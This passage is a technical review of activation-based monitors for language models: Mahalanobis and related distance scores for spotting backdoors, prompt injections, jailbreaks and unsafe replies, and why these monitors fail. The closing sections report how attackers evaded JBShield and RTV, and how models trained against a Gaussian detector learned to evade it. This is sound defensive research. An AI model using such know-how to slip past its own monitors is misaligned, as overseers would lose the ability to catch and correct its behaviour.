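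Bob's rule sometimes gives Alice's answer, so the experiment can also separate an unusual internal state from a bad action. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the two answers match and 0.790 where they differ, and Llama showed the same pattern. The distance was therefore detecting that the model was answering as Bob, or perhaps just the kind of name, whether or not the answer differed from Alice's. This is useful to developers who want to know when a model has switched to an unreliable method, but as an alarm for wrong answers, the distance would raise many false alarms on correct ones.

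### Changes between layers

Steering statistics usually describe one layer at a time. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, monitor how much the activation changes from each layer to the next. They read it at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. At each layer, they subtract the activation from the next layer's, giving a vector of changes δ, and compute

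s = √[sum over coordinates of ((δⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ)²]

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate j over 200 ordinary prompts. This is a Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal covariance matrix, which ignores correlations between coordinates. It gives one score per layer, or between 28 and 48 scores for the models they tested. They then standardise these scores, fit a full covariance matrix to them with shrinkage, and compute a second Mahalanobis distance.

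This design avoids much of the estimation problem described earlier, because 200 examples are enough to estimate one variance per coordinate and a matrix of at most 48 by 48.

Min and colleagues first tested the method on backdoors, using 56 combinations of model, trigger and unwanted behaviour. The triggers almost always worked on undefended models. On average, fewer than 1% of triggered prompts got past the monitor on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, 1.3% on Qwen2.5-14B and 4.2% on Llama-3-8B. The last two averages each exclude one combination, in which about 77% got past, because the model showed the backdoor behaviour even on clean prompts. Including these combinations raises the averages to 6.8% and 9.4%.

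The monitor also blocked between 12.5% and 15.7% of ordinary prompts on average, although the target was 10%. Min and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sample. The threshold is probably also slightly too low because their procedure holds each example out when computing the second covariance matrix, but not when computing the means and variances used at each layer.

The choice of layer matters when a system uses the same statistics for steering and monitoring. When the researchers monitored only the third layer from the end of Qwen2.5-7B, the average share of triggered prompts that went undetected rose from 0.9% to 14.2%, and it reached 70% for one trigger. Backdoors generally stood out most in middle or late layers, jailbreaks in early layers, and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model has to process) in middle layers. Developers choose the steering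 layer for its effect on behaviour, so the monitor may need a different layer and a new set of statistics.

### Harmful, or just out of place?

Min and colleagues tested the detection of prompt injection on matched pairs. Each pair consisted of a prompt containing an email or a coding question and a copy with an injected instruction added. This controls for topic, but not for the presence of an extra instruction. The researchers calibrated the monitor on other clean prompts of the same kind, because calibration on general instructions did not transfer to emails or code.

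The method caught every injection that asked for a harmless change of task, such as replying in a cipher. False positive rates were between about 13% and 19%. The method also caught all the malicious code injected into emails. In coding questions, it caught 43% of the malicious code on Llama-3-8B, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2-9B and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. In one example on Llama, a request to use a cipher scored 16.5 against a threshold of 5.6. Code that would give an outsider control of the machine scored 3.7, slightly less than the clean prompt. On this model, the score reflected how out of place the addition was much more than how dangerous it was.

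The monitor was also tested on jailbreak prompts from standard collections of attacks on chat models, which weren't designed to evade it. It flagged at least 92% of prompts that tell the model to play an unrestricted AI. On most models, it flagged a smaller share of harmful requests without such a framing (27% on Llama, 61% on Gemma, 65% on Qwen2.5-7B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B). These prompts differ from the 200 ordinary instructions in topic and often in format. The tests didn't include harmless prompts with equally odd framings, such as a game where the model plays a pirate, so it's unclear how many of those the monitor would flag.

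All of these tests measure how well the monitor detects unusual inputs from the internal states they produce. The monitor reads the state only once, before the reply, so it can't detect when an ordinary conversation goes wrong halfway through the answer.

### One ellipsoid against many sparse regions

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, September 2026) is the study closest to what a steering developer could do with existing statistics. The researchers used activations from the model that writes the reply, at the reply's last token. They fitted a single mean and full covariance matrix to about 165,000 safe examples, far more than any steering set discussed so far. These examples covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and everyday instructions, and included the safe parts of three safety benchmarks. The bad examples came from the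 unsafe parts of the same benchmarks, which cover harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks.

They compared the Mahalanobis distance with two methods based on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder turns each activation into 16,384 features, only around a hundred of which are active at once. Both methods group the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters. The simpler one keeps only the features that are active most often and measures the distance from the nearest cluster centre. The other learns which features matter for each cluster and scores an activation by how badly the autoencoder reconstructs it from those features. The table compares this second method with the Mahalanobis distance and a linear probe trained on unsafe examples. It lists the AUROC first, then the share of unsafe examples caught at a 5% false positive rate.

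| Model | Mahalanobis | Learned sparse regions | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756, 26% | 0.794, 36% | 0.982, 88% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892, 46% | 0.896, 69% | 0.993, 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913, 41% | 0.912, 45% | 0.972, 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914, 46% | 0.917, 58% | 0.993, 96% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843, 42% | 0.919, 72% | 0.990, 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901, 64% | 0.904, 64% | 0.983, 94% |

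On the five larger models, the average AUROC was 0.893 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.909 for the learned sparse regions. At a 5% false positive rate, however, the Mahalanobis distance caught an average of 48% of positive cases, and the sparse regions caught 62%.

A mixture of ordinary Gaussians, each with a diagonal covariance matrix, also caught about 61%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from replacing one large ellipsoid with several smaller regions. A developer can do this without a sparse autoencoder. The result fits the earlier example of two clusters whose pooled mean lies in the empty space between them.

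All the figures for methods that use no unsafe training data are probably somewhat optimistic, because Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires both safe and unsafe examples to calculate. A developer with only safe data could not tune the methods this way.

Harmless but unfamiliar text is a larger problem. Chen and colleagues tested the simpler sparse method on two kinds of benign text absent from its reference set, everyday sentence completions and ordinary requests for help. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples, the method flagged between 12% and 92% of these texts, depending on the model. When they added the new texts to the safe examples, the method's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. A value below 0.5 means that unsafe examples tended to look more normal than safe ones. They didn't test the Mahalanobis distance this way, but it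 would probably have similar trouble, since the combined monitor in MOOD flagged almost all of the harmless Swahili conversations.

Some safe and unsafe examples came from the same benchmarks, but most of the reference set consisted of mathematics, programming and general instructions. Differences in subject could therefore explain much of the separation in the table. The activations come from finished replies, so the scores could in principle detect a bad action, but the test didn't distinguish detecting a bad action from detecting an unusual topic.

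### What the scores add to a trained classifier

In direct comparisons, trained classifiers usually outperform covariance scores by a wide margin. Chen and colleagues' probe caught an average of 94% of unsafe examples across the five larger models, about twice as many as the Mahalanobis distance. Min and colleagues compared their monitor with LLMScan, a trained detector that tests how a model's internal computations respond to small interventions. On harmful requests without a jailbreak framing, LLMScan had an AUROC of at least 0.981 on all four models, while their monitor's ranged from 0.647 to 0.937. However, LLMScan runs the model 65 to 113 times per prompt, whereas the distance score uses the run that the model makes anyway.

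But these classifiers were tested on the same kinds of harm they had trained on, which favours them. Min and colleagues also trained classifiers on their per-layer scores and tested each on a type of backdoor left out of its training data. On Llama-3-8B, the best classifier missed an average of 5.6% of triggered prompts, compared with 9.4% for the distance alone. Some labelled examples therefore helped even with a new type of trigger, though the training and test attacks were all backdoors.

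MOOD is a harder test because its failures differ more from the training data. The guard model's recall fell from 90.8% on familiar failures to 31.3% on the seven unforeseen ones, and adding both OOD scores recovered about 8 of the roughly 60 percentage points lost. The gain is modest, but for small guard models it compares well with the gain from using a larger model. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both scores had slightly higher average recall (36.7%) than one with 32 billion parameters and no OOD scores (36.0%).

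The choice of OOD score affects how often the monitor flags harmless conversations. On Gemma 2 9B, perplexity alone gave almost three quarters of the Mahalanobis detector's gain, and the combined monitor flagged 10.9% of the harmless Swahili conversations with perplexity, compared with 98.4% with the Mahalanobis score. A developer who expects many unfamiliar but harmless users might reasonably prefer perplexity, although it needs a separate model, while the Mahalanobis score uses activations the guard model has already computed.

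Labelled examples of a related failure can help far more than either score. Feng and colleagues retrained a guard model based on Gemma 2 2B with added examples of assistants hiding their tool use, and its recall on lies about missing or failed tools rose from 0.1% to 16.7%. Adding the Mahalanobis score to the original guard model left that recall at 0.1%. But broadening the training data did not reliably help, since recall on insecure code stayed at zero whichever single failure type they added.

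Distance scores can also serve as inputs to a trained classifier. Chen and colleagues adjusted the score separately within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe examples (roughly 3,000) and 1% of the new benign texts (roughly 500). The adjustment can raise the score in clusters where unsafe examples are common and lower it in clusters where harmless new topics are common. After this adjustment, the learned sparse regions reached AUROCs between 0.976 and 0.990 on the test that included new benign texts, slightly above the supervised probe on all six models. A single adjustment for all clusters would not have changed the AUROC, because it would have left the scores in the same order.

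A developer who already steers with a difference of means would learn most from comparing a probe alone with the same probe plus a distance score, both using the chat model's own activations. The test failures would all have to be missing from the probe's training data, and the safe examples would have to include some new but harmless topics. None of these studies ran that comparison. MOOD comes closest, but its Mahalanobis score added little until it was computed from activations that safety training had already shaped.

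## Controlled studies of why distance in activation space fails

Benchmarks on language models measure how often a distance score fails to flag a problem, but they rarely show why. Researchers have studied the causes mostly in image classifiers, where they know which objects a model learned to recognise and can choose test images that isolate one cause at a time. Some causes are simple to fix, but others would remain whatever formula a developer used.

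### What a distance leaves out

Li and colleagues argue that training a classifier strengthens features that separate the known classes from each other, such as cats from trucks, but does nothing to produce features that separate those classes from everything else. A Mahalanobis score measures how unusual an input's features are compared with those of the training inputs. It can therefore miss an input from a different distribution that has ordinary features, and flag an input from the training distribution that has unusual ones. Li and colleagues conclude that no adjustment to the formula can remove these errors.

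Part of the problem would remain even with perfect knowledge of the normal data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an activation h comes from outside depends on the ratio

p(h | outside) / p(h | normal)

and a mean and covariance describe only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in one dimension, with normal values centred on 0, outside values centred on 2, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Distance from the true mean has an AUROC of 0.855, because it also treats large negative values as suspicious, although nearly all of them are normal. Measuring from a point infinitely far to the left raises the AUROC to 0.921, although a Gaussian centred there would describe the normal data terribly.

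The relative Mahalanobis distance partly addresses this problem by using a single broad Gaussian to represent points outside the known clusters, which supplies a numerator. Linderman and colleagues prove that this score closely tracks the log-odds that a point belongs to a known cluster rather than a new one, under conditions that include large clusters that are tight compared with the spread of their centres. The proof also assumes that new clusters are scattered in the same way as the known ones, which may not be true of an unforeseen failure. In Li and colleagues' tests, the relative distance helped on convolutional networks, an older design for image models, but made little difference or did slightly worse on vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models.

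### When the features overlap

Li and colleagues showed the simplest case of failure when they gave images of dogs to a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The classifier was 95% accurate on those three classes, but the dogs' features overlapped so heavily with the cats' that even a better-fitting ellipsoid around the cats' features would have enclosed the dogs'.

To measure this problem at a larger scale, the researchers took classifiers of 1,000 kinds of object and trained an "oracle" for each, a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and outside images. A real monitor could not do this. They count the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 as error that no feature-based score can avoid. On outside images that resembled the familiar ones, this error was still above 5% for the largest model, which had trained on internet-scale data. The figure is an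 estimate, not a strict limit, because the oracle can draw only flat boundaries and the Mahalanobis distance draws curved ones.

*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) formally describes a similar failure in models that predict what happens after a control input. Suppose that, for each unit by which the control departs from a demonstrated one, the real outcome changes by at least m and the predicted outcome by at most L, and that the out-of-distribution (OOD) score changes by at most K per unit of change in the prediction. If the prediction was accurate to begin with, a departure of d produces an error of at least (m − L)d but raises the score by at most KLd. With m = 1, L = 0.1 and K = 1, a departure of 5 units produces an error of at least 4.5 but raises the score by at most 0.5, so the alarm would not go off if the score started more than 0.5 below the threshold. The underlying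 fault is that the representation hardly responds to the change, so lowering the threshold would help only a little.

Adding outside examples during training can create the missing features, but only for inputs similar to those examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. The classifier recognised that bottles and cans were outside its two main classes but did poorly on hamsters and mice.

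Language models learn to predict text of every kind, so they are more likely than a three-class image classifier to develop features that separate good behaviour from bad. The probes that Chen and colleagues trained on unsafe examples are close to Li and colleagues' oracle, and they did far better than the Mahalanobis distance on the same activations. This suggests that the activations on those benchmarks almost always contained the information needed to detect unsafe examples, but the Mahalanobis distance did not capture it. Activations from subtler failures may overlap more with those from good behaviour, as the two characters' activations did on some of the quirky-model datasets.

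### The useful directions depend on the failure

Features can separate two groups well and still give a poor distance score, because the score adds up deviations in every direction. Suppose an anomaly shifts an activation by five standard deviations in only one direction. This adds 25 to the squared distance. In 32 dimensions, the squared distances of normal Gaussian activations have a standard deviation of 8, so the AUROC is about 0.95. In 4,096 dimensions, that standard deviation is about 90, and the AUROC falls to about 0.58 because ordinary variation in the other directions hides the shift.

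Li and colleagues measured this effect by giving the Mahalanobis distance an unfair advantage. They ran PCA on familiar and outside images together, then kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number worked best on those outside images. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across four classifiers. For the two vision transformers, it almost closed the gap between the distance and the oracle.

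A developer would need examples of the failure to choose these directions, and directions that improve detection of one failure can harm detection of another. On one of the transformers, the 32 directions that improved detection for one set of outside images made it much worse for photographs of textures and of plants and animals.

The right amount of regularisation also depends on the failure to be detected. Li and colleagues took the features of a convolutional network and gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into a plain Euclidean one. The fit to the normal data got steadily worse, but detection steadily improved. In the earlier example with three directions, heavy regularisation hid the anomaly because it lay in a direction with almost no normal variation. The outside images in Li and colleagues' experiment probably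 differed more in directions that already varied a lot. So a developer who sets separate apertures for steering and monitoring still can't choose the best monitoring aperture from normal data alone.

The most promising response is to compute the distance only over features tied to the behaviour of concern. Li and colleagues themselves argue that out-of-distribution detection needs a coarse description of the input. If a model of normal images tracked 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, any dog would look about 100 times as unusual as any cat, which would not help detect other animals. *Revisiting JBShield* applies this idea to language models by projecting activations onto refusal directions at several layers and token positions, then computing the Mahalanobis distance over the projections. In robotics, *RAFAIL* (2026) looks for unusual relationships between task-relevant objects instead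 of unusual scenes.

Measuring distance only on chosen features removes most of the irrelevant variation, but also any sign of a failure that leaves those features unchanged. Using several layers doesn't avoid the choice. Lee and colleagues' method for image classifiers combines the layers' distances by logistic regression, which needs examples of the anomalies to set the weights.

### Features of uneven length

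Some failures come from a poor fit to the normal data, and these are easier to repair. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, began by comparing two strong image classifiers. They set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The Mahalanobis distance accepted 58.2% of outside images on a SwinV2 transformer, but only 31.3% on a slightly less accurate vision transformer (ViT).

They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If features follow a Gaussian, their squared lengths cluster around the trace of the covariance Σ plus the squared length of the mean μ. With 1,024 dimensions, a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in each direction, about 95% of vectors have lengths between 30.6 and 33.4. SwinV2's feature lengths varied far more than its fitted Gaussian implied, both within classes and between them. Short vectors tended to get low distances whether or not the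 image was familiar. Shortening the feature vectors of unfamiliar images made detection worse, and lengthening them improved it. The detector often missed plain black or single-colour images because they produce weak activations.

The fix is to divide every feature vector by its own length before estimating the means and covariance, and to do the same to each new vector. On SwinV2, this cut the share of outside images let through from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 classifiers and five sets of outside images, the average share fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the classifiers improved. Two of the three exceptions were trained with a recipe called augreg, which already produced feature lengths close to those expected under a Gaussian. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with simple noise images, counting a test as failed if more than 10% of the images got through. Three models failed 5, 10 and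 14 of these tests without normalisation, and none with it.

The normalised distance also did better than the relative distance, which let through 41.8% of outside images without normalisation and 38.9% with it. But even the best version let through more than a third on average, so uneven lengths were only part of the problem.

Normalisation also discards an activation's length. An activation and its double get the same score, so a fault that changed only the length would go undetected. In Finlayson and colleagues' experiment, the growth of activations through later layers was enough to separate natural states from synthetic ones. A developer who normalises should probably keep the length as a separate score.

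### Do transformers make distances worse?

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, report that feature-based scores have the largest performance gap between convolutional networks and transformers. If this applied to the Mahalanobis distance, it would be bad news for language models, nearly all of which are transformers. Their own results show the opposite for that score. These are average AUROCs for three classifiers of the same 1,000 kinds of object, with about 1% of the training images available to fit each score:

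| Score | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT (transformer) | Swin (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised lengths | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 |
| CORE | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 |

The plain Mahalanobis distance did better on both transformers, and normalisation removed much of the difference between the three models. The nearest-neighbour score, which measures the distance to similar training examples, collapsed on ViT. Using all the training images raised it to 0.778, so the small sample seems to explain most of the drop.

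Training can matter more than architecture for how well the Mahalanobis distance detects outside images. Müller and Hein tested four versions of one medium-sized ViT, pretrained on the same large image collection with different recipes. The distance missed between 25.7% and 54.2% of outside images, depending on the version. Normalisation narrowed that range to 27.5–38.2%. A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor that works on one language model will work on another with the same design.

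CORE also addresses the problem of mixed signals. It splits each feature vector into the part along the weights of the predicted class, which determines how confident the prediction is, and the remainder. For each class, it learns the typical direction of the remainder. It then adds a confidence score to a measure of how well a new remainder matches that direction. Its AUROC averaged 0.849 over five settings, compared with 0.836 for the normalised Mahalanobis distance. The gain is small, but the split would suit steering. A developer could score an activation's position along the steering vector separately from its distance in all other directions, so that ordinary variation in topic would not obscure a shift in the behaviour being steered.

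### A few enormous coordinates in language models

Scale is also a problem in many language models, because a few activation coordinates are far larger than the rest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), these large values occur in fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They persist from the early to the middle layers and fade towards the final layers.

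The size of massive activations hardly depends on what the text says. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across various models, their magnitude in a given coordinate stays fixed regardless of the input. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as acting like constant bias terms.

When some tokens in the reference set have a huge value in one coordinate and others don't, that coordinate's variance becomes enormous, which distorts the methods developers use to make the covariance matrix manageable. A large value shared by every token doesn't affect an exact Mahalanobis distance, because subtracting the mean removes it. The coordinate's units don't affect it either, because the inverse covariance cancels them.

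PCA is the clearest case. In the middle layers of models with very large activations, *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance, whereas models without them needed hundreds. *In-Distribution Steering* keeps enough directions to cover 40% of the variance. A rule like this could keep only one direction in those layers, though *In-Distribution Steering* may avoid most of this problem by using only the last token of each prompt.

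Shrinkage is also vulnerable to a single coordinate with very high variance, because it uses the average variance. Suppose 4,094 coordinates have a variance of 1, one has a variance of 0.01, and one has a variance of a million. The average is about 245, so shrinking by 1% is equivalent to λ = 2.5. A deviation of ten standard deviations in the lowest-variance coordinate then adds only 0.4 to the squared distance. Without the highest-variance coordinate, it would add about 50.

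Dividing each activation by its length, the fix that worked on image classifiers, would do almost nothing here. Suppose one coordinate is always 8,000 and the rest of the activation has a length of 40. If the rest doubles to 80, the total length rises only from 8,000.1 to 8,000.4, so dividing by it leaves the doubling almost unchanged.

Language researchers have simple remedies for comparing directions that should also work for distances. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that, in two Gemma models, these coordinates made directions for negation in different languages look much more alike than they were, and set them to zero before comparing. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) suggests subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This doesn't change an exact Mahalanobis distance, but it puts all coordinates on the same scale before PCA or shrinkage. In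 the example above, the deviation in the coordinate that varies least would then add about 99.

### Unusual is not the same as wrong

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector and found that it still missed some of the model's errors. They argue that a runtime monitor should be judged by the mistakes it stops. They call an input "out of model scope" if the model gives the wrong answer on it. A model that generalises well can be right on an unfamiliar input, and it can still be wrong on a familiar one.

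The scope is clearly defined whenever there is a right answer, but "out of distribution" often has no clear definition. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test images in steps, their example classifier's accuracy fell gradually from 94% to 38%, and no point in the decline marks where the images left the original distribution.

Which monitor looks best also depends on whether the target is the model's errors or outside images. The researchers compared six monitors, including the Mahalanobis distance, in 54 combinations of model and outside data. A simple monitor that draws boxes around normal features caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way for outside images. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites later studies that similarly found that methods tuned for OOD detection generally do worse at detecting failures.

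One reply is that a distance over internal features is not purely an OOD score. Dario and colleagues, who include Guérin, point out that unusual features may come from unusual data or from a model processing ordinary data incorrectly, and the score is not enough to tell which. They therefore classify such scores as monitors of the model's behaviour, not of its input, and test them against the model's errors.

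They tested their three kinds of monitor on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. It made errors on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic images. The internal-feature monitor used boxes fitted to correct detections, not a covariance matrix:

| What the monitor checks | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position and angle | 23% | 20% |
| Brightness and other simple image properties | 20% | 19% |
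| Internal features | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The monitors mostly caught different errors, which supports using them together. The internal features gave by far the fewest false alarms. But the combined monitors missed half the errors and rejected two in five correct results, which Dario and colleagues consider inadequate for safety-critical systems.

The internal monitor did much worse on corrupted images. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor caught only 6% of those errors. The simple image check caught all of them, but only because it rejected every image. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor uses features from the same network that the noise disturbs. A language model alarm that uses the model's own activations depends on the model in the same way, so it may be worth adding a separate check on the input that takes little compute.

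*VLA-Scope* (2026) tested a robot-control model that turns images and instructions into movements in several kinds of unfamiliar conditions. The model failed in 27.5% of runs when the layout of objects changed and in 77.5% when the camera changed. An alarm that detects only unfamiliarity would treat these cases alike, so *VLA-Scope* adds a second stage that predicts whether an unfamiliar run will fail. The AUROC of this prediction rose from 0.685 after ten actions to 0.850 after sixty, so it became useful only once the robot had been moving for a while.

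*PREFAIL* (2026) likewise reports that OOD-based detectors tend to predict failure too confidently early in a run. *RAFAIL* describes an earlier system that avoids some false alarms by requiring both an unusual observation and an uncertain choice of action. This combination beat either signal alone on most tasks. For a language model, the equivalent might be to require both a large distance and a suspicious probe reading. This would cut false alarms on harmless Swahili conversations, for example, but would also miss every failure that the probe misses.

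As a compromise, *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes testing a monitor on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together. For a language model, such a test would need bad replies to ordinary prompts and good replies to strange ones, in realistic proportions.

Guérin and colleagues' argument also affects how to choose the reference set. Their network had misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and the features of these images tended to be outliers. Leaving them out when fitting the box monitor raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. A few outliers can stretch a box more than they distort a covariance matrix, but a steering set of 200 replies may contain a much larger share of bad examples. Developers should therefore check the replies before treating their activations as normal, even if all the prompts were harmless.

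## Tests under attack, and what sharing statistics adds to the risk

The failures described so far were unintentional. On a public system, some people will also try to evade the monitor, and some kinds of training can accidentally teach a model to evade it. Detection rates measured on ordinary data poorly predict how well the monitor will work in either case.

### Three sources of pressure

Users control only the prompt, but they can craft and try as many prompts as they like. If the model's weights are public, they can also study the model on their own machines.

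People with access to training can change the model, for example by planting a backdoor. They can also slip bad examples into the data. If those examples reach the reference set, they change what counts as normal for the alarm.

Developers can also reward low alarm scores without meaning any harm. They might discard flagged replies and train on the rest, or release whichever version of a model sets off the fewest alarms. Either choice favours both models that behave well and models whose bad behaviour the monitor misses.

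Distance scores on whole activation vectors have done badly under all three. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that monitors reading raw activations, including Gaussian monitors, could fail against crafted inputs and tampered training. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, report that a Gaussian detector flagged 99.3% of evasive replies at first but failed after they trained the model against it.

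### Why one distance score is exposed

A distance alarm checks only whether a state lies inside an ellipsoid. Every state inside passes, whatever behaviour it leads to.

In many dimensions, the ellipsoid also allows large changes along a single direction. Suppose normal activations are Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions and the alarm flags 1% of them. The average squared distance is 4,096 and the threshold is about 4,310. A state at the average distance can therefore move 14 standard deviations along one direction without setting off the alarm, because the move adds only about 14² = 196 to the squared distance. If that direction determines whether the model complies with a harmful request, the alarm will miss a change that a simple probe would probably catch.

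The rule is also fixed, so anyone who knows the mean, covariance and threshold can work out in advance whether a state will pass. It still takes experiments to find out whether a harmful state exists inside the ellipsoid and whether a prompt can produce it. Researchers first faced these questions with image classifiers.

### A warning from image classifiers

Small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Lee and colleagues proposed their Mahalanobis score partly to detect such images. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting these images is closely related to classifying them correctly, although detection had looked easier.

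Suppose a detector labels an original image correctly and, for every image within distance ε of it, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. This detector can be turned into a classifier that correctly labels every version of the original altered by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, the classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches all images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the original is in range. Any accepted image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label is correct.

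The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof can be used to check claims about detectors. Leaving computation aside, claiming to detect changes of size ε is as strong as claiming to classify correctly under changes of size ε/2. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Lee and colleagues' results implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy against changes of up to 10 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, when the best known classifier reached 59%.

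Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, made without knowledge of the detector. In the more recent *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), a Mahalanobis detector's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when the attack took the detector into account.

Tramèr's proof concerns small changes to an input that has one correct label. A jailbreak can be any text, so the proof doesn't set a limit for language models. But the same standard of evidence applies, so a detector needs testing against people who know how it works.

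### JBShield: one set of vectors for alarm and steering

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is a defence that uses the same vectors to detect jailbreaks and to steer the model away from complying with them. It is one of the few combined systems that other researchers have since attacked, though it doesn't use a covariance matrix.

Zhang and colleagues compared activations at the last token of harmless requests, plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. The main direction of difference between harmful and harmless requests gives a "toxic" vector, and the main direction between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests gives a "jailbreak" vector. The alarm uses cosine similarity to measure how far a new prompt's activation has shifted along each vector, and goes off only if both scores are high. Steering then adds the toxic vector, which makes the model treat the request as more dangerous,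 and subtracts the jailbreak vector. The researchers used just 30 prompts of each kind to set the vectors, thresholds and steering strengths.

Across five models and nine kinds of jailbreak, detection accuracy averaged 95%, and steering cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks designed to get past the defence. These never succeeded in ten of the fifteen combinations of model and attack, and succeeded at most 18% of the time in the other five.

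*Revisiting JBShield* describes a stronger informed test on Llama-3-8B, the one model on which all of those attacks had failed. In the attacker's best setting, 53.4% of the attack prompts succeeded against the alarm alone and 30.7% succeeded with steering added. Recalibrating the defence with 10 to 50 prompts of each kind didn't help much, and the success rates stayed above 43% against the alarm alone and 26% with steering.

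The alarm failed because it required two high scores and one stayed low. A developer who requires suspicious results from both a distance score and a probe would create the same weakness.

### Representation Trajectory Verification

*Revisiting JBShield* also proposes a replacement alarm, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It uses 15 numbers, chosen for their connection to refusal, rather than whole activation vectors.

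At each of three layers (18, 25 and 32), the refusal direction is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones. For a new prompt, RTV computes the cosine similarity between each layer's direction and that layer's activation at each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 similarities.

RTV fits a mean and covariance matrix, with shrinkage, to the similarities from 100 harmless prompts, and does the same for 100 plain harmful prompts. A prompt's score is the smaller of its Mahalanobis distances to the two fits. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores on these 200 prompts, for a target false positive rate of 5%.

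Plain harmful prompts therefore count as normal. This makes sense as long as the model refuses them without help, because RTV then only has to catch prompts that resemble neither group. It needs no examples of jailbreaks.

Using 15 dimensions also removes most of the estimation problem. A hundred examples provide almost seven per dimension, and even 20 examples per group worked well. But with 10 per group, the threshold rose from about 5 to 11 and detection fell to 79%.

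RTV separated the prompts made to defeat JBShield from legitimate ones with an AUROC of 0.99. With the 5% false positive target, it caught all 164 of them. The actual false positive rate was 7% on harmless prompts and 3% on plain harmful ones, and the 7% is more relevant because most real traffic is harmless. At 1% false positives, RTV caught 81%, but that figure depends on the scores of the top two or three legitimate prompts because the test included only 200.

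Results on nine standard jailbreaks, with 50 prompts of each, were less even:

| Kind of jailbreak | RTV | JBShield |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds, including encoded and translated requests | 100% | 97–100% |
| Prompts that users shared online | 96% | 91% |
| Optimised strings added to a request (GCG) | 88% | 98% |
| Automatically written role-play (AutoDAN) | 72% | 97% |
| Natural-sounding prompts refined by a language model (PAIR) | 58% | 77% |

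JBShield had the advantage of 30 training examples of each kind, and it assumes that the defender knows which kind to expect. Even so, 58% is a serious weakness. Natural-sounding jailbreaks most resemble ordinary conversation, and *Revisiting JBShield* reports that their activations lie close to those of harmless prompts.

In the strongest informed test, the attacker knew everything about RTV, including its means, covariances and threshold. The attack succeeded on 7% of prompts and took about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. All the experiments used one model, Llama-3-8B. None tested attacks on the embeddings, the vectors that represent the words of a prompt inside the model, which is an important gap given Bailey and colleagues' results.

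### Does evasion conflict with the attacker's aim?

*Revisiting JBShield* attributes the 7% to a conflict between the attacker's two goals. To get a harmful answer, the attacker has to weaken refusal, which changes the similarities that RTV measures. To avoid the alarm, the attacker has to make those similarities match the ones from harmless prompts. On this account, the few successful attacks were on requests for which the conflict happened to be weak. They took 181 search steps on average, compared with about 515 over all prompts.

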